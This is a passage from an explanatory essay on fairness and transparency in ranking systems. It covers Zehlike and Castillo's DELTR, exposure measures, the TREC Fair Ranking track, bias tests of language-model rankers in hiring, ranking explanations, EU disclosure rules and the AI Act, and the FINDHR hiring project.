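Both methods start from finished scores. Zehlike and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, changed how a model learns to score. Ordinary learning to rank adjusts a model until its lists resemble a set of example lists, so it also learns any prejudice in the examples. Their method, DELTR, adds a penalty U for unequal exposure to the usual measure of error, L:

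Total loss = L + γU, where U = max(0, Exposure(G₀) − Exposure(G₁))²

G₁ is the protected group, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the protected group has less exposure than the other group. Its target is equal exposure, not exposure in proportion to relevance, although L favours rankings close to the example lists. To keep the calculation manageable, DELTR estimates exposure from each candidate's probability of being ranked first.

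Castillo's essay defines G₁ as the protected group but prints this penalty with the groups reversed, as max(0, Exposure(G₁) − Exposure(G₀))². Training with the printed formula would correct only lists that favoured the protected group. If the protected group's exposure were 0.39 and the other group's 0.71, the penalty would be zero and training would do nothing about the gap. The DELTR paper has the groups in the right order, which gives a penalty of 0.32², or about 0.10. Zehlike and Castillo treat unequal exposure as disparate impact, whereas Singh and Joachims call it disparate treatment.

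Zehlike and Castillo tested DELTR on a search for experts among 1,092 people who had written to mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. Women made up 10.5% of them. Each of the 60 search topics had between 7 and 20 experts, all counted as equally expert. The researchers deliberately biased the training lists by placing male experts first, followed by female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts.

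Standard learning to rank exaggerated this bias and put all the women at the bottom, including the experts. A "colourblind" model, which was not given gender as an input, found the most experts and gave men and women almost equal exposure. Among the methods designed for fairness, DELTR with a large γ came closest to its accuracy.

The colourblind model succeeded largely because the experiment added a bias that was unrelated to what people wrote in their emails. In another test, on engineering students, the colourblind model was among the worst for both accuracy and exposure. Students from public high schools tended to get better university grades than private-school students with the same entrance scores, and a model that knew the type of school could allow for this. Hiding group membership helps when the examples are biased against the group, but it can hurt when the other data understate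 the group's ability.

Castillo's essay had suggested re-ranking the training lists by a fairness rule before a model learns from them. Zehlike and Castillo tested this kind of pre-processing with FA\*IR. When they set the target share of women in the W3C lists to 10.5%, the trained model still ranked all the women last. When they raised it to 20.5%, the bias reversed. The model moved women to the top because they were women, and accuracy fell sharply. The same reversal occurred with the engineering students when women were the protected group. These results cover only one re-ranking method and a few target shares, but they suggest that a modest change to the training lists can have either no effect or far too large an effect.

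DELTR also has a setting, γ, that is hard to choose. The experiments used values from 3,000 to 50 million, and Zehlike and Castillo had no systematic way to pick one. They claimed that DELTR cannot overcompensate, because the penalty disappears once exposure is equal, but this is true only if equal exposure is the right target. Among the engineering students, women had lower grades on average, and moving towards equal exposure made the ranking less accurate.

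Zehlike and Castillo also gave a legal reason to prefer training to re-ranking, citing the 2009 US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough, and the court ruled in favour of the mostly white firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. By analogy, an employer who sees a ranking and then moves people because of race or sex may be discriminating against those who drop. This objection applies to Castillo's own FA\*IR. It may also apply to DELTR, whose penalty uses group membership too, although the penalty is applied before any real applicant has a score. *FairSearch*, the software described in *A Tool For Fairness in Ranked Search Results* (2019), offered both methods as free libraries that work with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine.

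### Whether a high position brings a benefit

All these methods assume that a better position helps the person who gets it. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), including Zehlike, accepted that exposure is often a useful measure but argued that it can be a poor proxy for benefit. An employer who discriminates against women may pass over a woman even if she is ranked first. Patro and colleagues also cited Sühr and colleagues' finding that the effect of a fair order depends on the job and the candidates' profiles. Benefit also depends on timing. Two job candidates who take turns at the top have equal exposure after two searches, but if the employer fills the job after the first search, only one has benefited.

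Early clicks and sales raise an item's estimated relevance, which raises its later positions, so a seller who gets exposure late may never catch up. Links to "similar items" draw attention to products that never appeared in the main ranking. Sellers may respond to a fairness rule by creating duplicate profiles to get more exposure.

Researchers who still use exposure have mostly responded by improving how they estimate it. An academic paper with far more citations than its neighbours draws attention wherever it appears in a list, so the usual formula misjudges exposure across the whole list. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) developed a method that avoids such lists by swapping items between the orders in a probabilistic ranking until fewer of them stand out from their neighbours. In tests, users saw far fewer lists with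 unreliable exposure estimates, with no loss of relevance or fairness.

In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that attention is not always welcome. A doctor gains nothing from appearing first in a search for bad doctors. Women can get their share of total attention and still be worse off if most of it comes from negative searches. The researchers gave attention from negative queries a negative value, and found that measures without this correction often overstated how fair rankings were, especially to groups. Biega, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2018 paper on equity of attention.

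They also replaced the sum of everyone's gaps with the largest gap for any one person. On data about 6,200 people from the doctor-review site RateMDs, their method reduced this largest gap by about 70%, compared with 28% for the 2018 method. On data from a 2021 search benchmark, both methods reduced it by 69%. The new method did worse on the 2018 measure, so protecting the worst-off person can leave larger gaps for others. Better estimates of exposure do not resolve the objection about employers, because a researcher has to observe interviews or jobs to find out whether a candidate benefits.

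### Lessons from a shared benchmark

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organises shared tests for search systems, ran a Fair Ranking track from 2019 to 2022. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes the first year, in which teams reordered abstracts of academic papers. The organisers revealed the groups only after the teams had submitted their systems. They measured fairness twice, grouping authors first by their country's level of economic development and then by their citation records. The order of the systems differed between the two measurements, so a system that is fair by one definition may not be fair by another. Shuffling the papers at random scored well on fairness but was the least useful to searchers.

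The organisers also had trouble with the data. They counted a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, but searchers may click more on papers by famous authors, which is the bias the track was meant to counter. The lists came from the top six positions of an existing search engine, so reordering them could not help authors whom that engine had left out. The organisers did not release labels for authors' gender because of privacy and ethical concerns.

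By 2022 the task was to find Wikipedia articles for volunteers to improve. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) explained that a target matching the current mix of relevant articles would reward Wikipedia's existing biases, while a target of equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance. As a compromise, the organisers averaged the mix among relevant articles with the distribution of the world's population for location, and with an equal split for gender.

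Five teams took part. In the task that required one list per query, the final score was fairness multiplied by accuracy. A system that ranked by relevance alone came second, with 0.325 against the winner's 0.363, and no system scored higher on fairness. Deliberate efforts at fairness helped more in the other task, which required 100 lists per query. The best system there chose adaptively from a pool of rankings and had an exposure error of 1.12, about half the 2.22 for a system that ranked by relevance alone. Only two teams entered this task, but the result fits the theory that exposure is easier to share over many lists than within one.

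### Language models that rank candidates

Exposure has since become a way to test language models used in recruitment. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats it as the right measure of fairness because recruiters look mostly at the top candidates, whether or not they hire them. A model can have high overall accuracy and still consistently rank one version of the same candidate lower than another.

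*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-examined data from a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan. In that study, three language models ranked sets of 80 equally qualified candidates of different races and genders, using 39,814 pairings of a job description with a candidate set. When candidates are equally qualified, proportional exposure means equal exposure, which avoids the dispute over whether a score reflects merit. Wilson and Caliskan averaged their results by model or occupation, which can hide individual jobs in which one group ranks much lower.

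*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared how models ranked candidates with feminine and with masculine wording. The models convert texts into numbers and rank candidates by how closely they match a project description. In French, the two top-ten lists from one version of the E5 model had an overlap of 0.20, which corresponds to three or four shared names. The lists from a smaller version shared no names in French or German. The wording did not change the order in Dutch, which marks gender less.

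The larger E5 model also moved candidates by an average of 525 positions in French, but most of these moves were far below the point where a recruiter would stop reading. By the usual visibility formula, falling from 1st to 10th place reduces exposure from 1 to 0.29, while falling from 600th to 1,125th reduces it only from 0.11 to 0.10. Another model, Arctic Embed, moved candidates by an average of 162 positions in French but gave almost no overall advantage to either gender. It could pass a test that compares only group averages, even though changing the gender of a few words could move an individual candidate a long way.

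## Transparency and the later work on hiring systems

Checking a ranking for fairness requires information that usually only the company running the system has, such as relevance scores and the names of candidates who did not make the list. In the last part of the essay, Castillo argued for more openness and, citing the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, gave four reasons: transparency lets people test claims about a system, supports ethical compliance, shows whether the system's objectives match those of its users, and makes trade-offs visible.

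All four apply to recruitment software. A vendor may claim that its product ignores sex, and an employer bound by discrimination law needs a way to test that claim. The vendor may have tuned the product to generate as many messages as possible, while the employer wants good hires. And if the vendor has made the rankings slightly less relevant in order to share exposure among candidates, the employer can judge that choice only if it knows about it.

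### Two disputes over search results

Castillo took his examples from web search. In August 2018 President Donald Trump called Google's results "rigged", saying that a search for "Trump News" returned only negative coverage. Castillo expected more accusations like this and thought that openness about how search engines rank results would help the public trust that the engines are politically neutral.

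Anyone can check whether the results are mostly negative by running the search many times and reading the articles. But a mostly negative set would not show that Google had skewed the results, since most of the coverage available that day may have been negative too. Castillo cited a framework for political searches on social media that measures bias in the items matching a query separately from bias added by the ranking. This requires a good sample of the matching items, which outsiders can rarely get for the whole web. No study of search results can establish what anyone at the company intended.

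The dispute over paid listings was simpler because searchers only needed to know whether somebody had paid for a position, which a search engine can disclose without revealing its formula. Early search engines mixed paid results with ordinary ones, under labels such as "featured listings" that did not make the payment clear. Consumer groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, which warned search engines about deceptive practices in 2002. The improvement in disclosure may not have lasted, since Castillo noted that, according to some observers, ads blended into the results more than they had a few years earlier.

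Castillo also quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on why bias is harder to notice in search than in broadcasting. Viewers can see that the evening news skipped a protest, but people reading a filtered feed do not know what the filter removed. Similarly, a recruiter who reads only the first ten names on a list does not know whom the ranking placed lower.

### Why companies keep rankings secret

Castillo wrote that platforms keep their methods opaque through business secrets and obfuscation, but did not discuss the case for secrecy. Companies usually argue that people who know a formula can manipulate it, for instance by pasting the words of a job advertisement into a CV, which makes the ranking worse for everyone. Their other usual argument is that competitors could copy a method that was expensive to develop.

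The worry about manipulation is most convincing when a ranker relies on signals that are easy to fake, such as keywords. It is weaker for qualities that are hard to fake. If a nurse learns that a hospital's software ranks applicants higher for having a specialist certificate, and earns one, the hospital benefits too. Secrecy also favours those with money, because a large seller can pay consultants to work out a formula by experiment and a job seeker cannot. A company that keeps its formula from the public can still publish the results of a fairness test or show the formula to a regulator in confidence.

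Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* that the vendor who produced a ranking should explain it, because the vendor is better placed to do so. They accepted that outsiders can audit or reverse-engineer a system, but objected that this puts a heavy burden on users.

### A nutritional label for rankings

Yang and colleagues built Ranking Facts, a web tool that summarizes a ranked list. The summary is similar to the label that manufacturers must print on packaged food, which lets shoppers find out what is in the food without testing it.

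| Part of the label | Contents |
|---|---|
| Recipe | The attributes in the scoring formula and their weights |
| Ingredients | The attributes most strongly linked to a high position, whether or not the formula includes them |
| Stability | How much the data or the weights would have to change to alter the order |
| Fairness | The results of three statistical tests, one of them FA\*IR |
| Diversity | Each category's share of the top ten and of the whole list |

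Their main example ranks computer science departments in the United States. The recipe includes students' average scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, but the GRE has no real link to a department's position. The detailed view explains this by showing that the range and median of the scores are very similar in the top ten and in the whole list. Someone who read only the formula would have thought the test mattered.

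To measure stability, the tool fits a straight line to the scores, sorted from highest to lowest. The ranking counts as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or less, because neighbouring departments' scores are so close that a small error could change their order. This cut-off makes sense only for scores on a standard scale, because multiplying every score by ten would make the line ten times as steep without changing the ranking.

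To assess fairness, Yang and colleagues compared large and small departments. The diversity charts show that every department in the top ten is large. If half of all departments were small, fair coin tosses would produce such a top ten only about once in 1,024 attempts, so the list would fail the FA\*IR test. Failing the test would not settle whether the list is unfair. The data include a count of publications, and a department with more staff will usually publish more, but a small department with excellent researchers could reasonably object to a formula that rewards the total.

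The tool could test only attributes with two values, such as large and small. Yang and colleagues did not report whether readers understood the labels. A label also describes the list as a whole, so it does not explain why a particular department is in 40th place.

### Explaining a single position

*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) presents LISTEN, a method for explaining an article's position in a ranking. The team developed it at Blendle, a Dutch news service that sends each user a ranked selection of articles. LISTEN changes one feature of an article at a time and measures how much the ranking changes, giving more weight to changes near the top. The features that change the ranking most become the explanation.

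They illustrated this with a score of 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.5c. Features a and b range from 0 to 1, but c never falls below 0.6. The top article has the maximum for all three and scores 1.0, while the next scores between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Feature | Weight | Lowest value | Top article's score at that value | Still first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | No |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |

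Feature c has the largest weight and contributes half of the top article's score, but every article gets at least 0.3 points from it. Only a change in b can move the top article out of first place, so LISTEN selects b as the explanation.

LISTEN took about 30 seconds per article on an ordinary laptop, too slow for a service that needs millions of explanations. The researchers therefore trained a neural network that imitated it in about a millisecond with 98.7% accuracy. They showed readers only the features that had pushed an article up the list, to avoid telling people that they were seeing an article because they disliked its topic.

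For 14 days, half of the readers with a personal selection saw these explanations. The other half saw Blendle's existing ones, which followed rules of thumb and did not necessarily give the real cause. After seeing a new explanation, readers opened an article within two minutes in 11.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the old ones. Neither this difference nor any other was statistically significant.

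ter Hoeve and colleagues concluded that faithful explanations were safe to use. They had not been trying to change what people read, and Blendle wanted to be sure that the explanations would not put readers off. But the test gives no evidence that faithful explanations help anyone. Readers seldom looked at explanations at all, and they behaved much the same whether the reason was true or merely plausible. A company could therefore give convincing but false reasons without its users noticing, so somebody else has to check.

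Explanations designed to persuade have also had disappointing results. In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner wrote explanations that addressed people's reasons for avoiding news, such as distrust, but these did not persuade them.

### How to tell whether an explanation is faithful

Changing one feature at a time was reasonable at Blendle, which had made sure that its features were uncorrelated. But job candidates' features, such as years of experience and years since graduation, are often correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it places features that matter more to a particular model higher, stable if it is the same for every model, however the training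 turned out, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies mainly on experience, and the next produces one that relies mainly on years since graduation. The two models may rank candidates almost identically, but a faithful explanation of one is wrong about the other. A company can avoid the contradiction by reporting the two features as tied. If it explains only the model currently in use, the explanation a candidate receives may change after an update even though their position does not.

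Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, is the drop in score when the model is given only the features named in the explanation, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when the model is given all the other features instead, so a large drop is good.

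Two explanations of the same score can disagree. In an invented example, a CV gets 0.6 for management experience, which two sections mention, and 0.4 for a language certificate, for a total of 1.0. One explanation names the first of the two sections, and the other names the certificate.

| Explanation names | Drop when the model sees only this | Drop when the model sees all but this |
|---|---|---|
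| One section on experience | 0.4 | 0 |
| Language certificate | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The section is the better explanation by sufficiency and the certificate by comprehensiveness, so a regulator who demands "faithful" explanations would have to specify which measure to use.

### EU rules on disclosing how rankings work

European law now requires some of the openness that Castillo wanted. Under Article 5 of the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, search engines and online marketplaces must describe the main parameters that determine a ranking and their relative importance. They must also explain how payment can affect a ranking. They do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people harm consumers by manipulating the results.

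The Digital Services Act of 2022 has a similar rule for users. Under Article 27, an online platform that ranks or recommends content must state the main parameters it uses in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Regulators can also require these companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their ranking systems, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

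The parameters that companies must publish correspond roughly to the recipe on the nutritional label. Neither Article 5 nor Article 27 requires companies to publish anything like the label's fairness tests, so a marketplace could comply with both articles even if small sellers never reached its top ten. Evidence on compliance is limited, but the European Commission's first review of the 2019 regulation, in 2023, found that many platforms did not yet comply fully.

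The Commission has proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines, so lawmakers would have to renegotiate that act first. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported on 25 October 2026 that national governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus four days earlier, but that the European Parliament did not yet have one.

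Job candidates get little from either law. The 2019 regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers, which can include a freelancer on TaskRabbit but not someone applying for a job. The Digital Services Act covers platforms such as LinkedIn, but not the software employers use internally to sort applications.

### Recruitment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of this gap. Annex III classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Their providers will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell candidates when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. The act sets no minimum share for any group and prescribes no measure of fairness, so it does not specify how much presence is sufficient.

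These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older ranking tool without meeting the new requirements, for a period that depends on how regulators interpret "significant".

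One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

An employer cannot check how a system ranks ethnic minorities without data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation, which amends the Act, extends this permission to employers who use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. It also lets public bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain the documentation they need through the authorities that supervise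 the market.

### Castillo's hiring project

Castillo's research moved towards the same legal and practical problems. From November 2022 Castillo coordinated FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), an EU-funded project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring. A report of the same name in CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the project's first 18 months. It lists partners well outside computer science, including the recruitment company Randstad, specialists in law and ethics, and two organisations that work with women and with vulnerable groups.

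The 2018 essay dealt with ranked lists and the models that produce them. FINDHR's researchers also considered what the people involved should do. They wrote a guide to help product managers and developers build bias detection into their software from the design stage. Their auditing method checks for bias at each stage Castillo described in 2018, from the training data to the re-ranked list. A separate protocol sets out how to monitor a recruitment system while complying with discrimination and data protection law. The project also produced a 30-hour course on ethics, law and fair rankings. AlgorithmWatch's *Just Hiring! How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* presents the findings as three toolkits for developers, personnel staff and policymakers.

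Job seekers from under-represented groups helped shape FINDHR's work through participatory research. The project also asked people to donate their CVs and received more than 1,000 complete submissions. Earlier studies often had to use substitutes for job applications, such as the W3C mailing lists. The donated CVs do not represent European job seekers in general, because the donors were volunteers and most of the submissions were in Spanish.

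Some of the project's papers continued technical work that the essay had left unfinished. Clara Rus, Andrew Yates and Maarten de Rijke tested pre-processing, which suits recruitment because the finished model does not need a candidate's sex as an input. On two real datasets, pre-processing made rankings more diverse by gender without affecting individual fairness. This was a better result than Zehlike and Castillo had obtained by re-ranking the training lists.

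In another paper, Jose Alvarez, Antonio Mastropietro and Salvatore Ruggieri modelled a recruiter who reads applications in the order the software supplies, stops after finding enough good ones, and judges less consistently when tired. Even when the selection met a group fairness rule, two equally good candidates could get different treatment because one came later in the list. Re-ranking cannot remove this problem, because someone always comes later, but an employer could reduce it by giving several recruiters the same applications in different orders.
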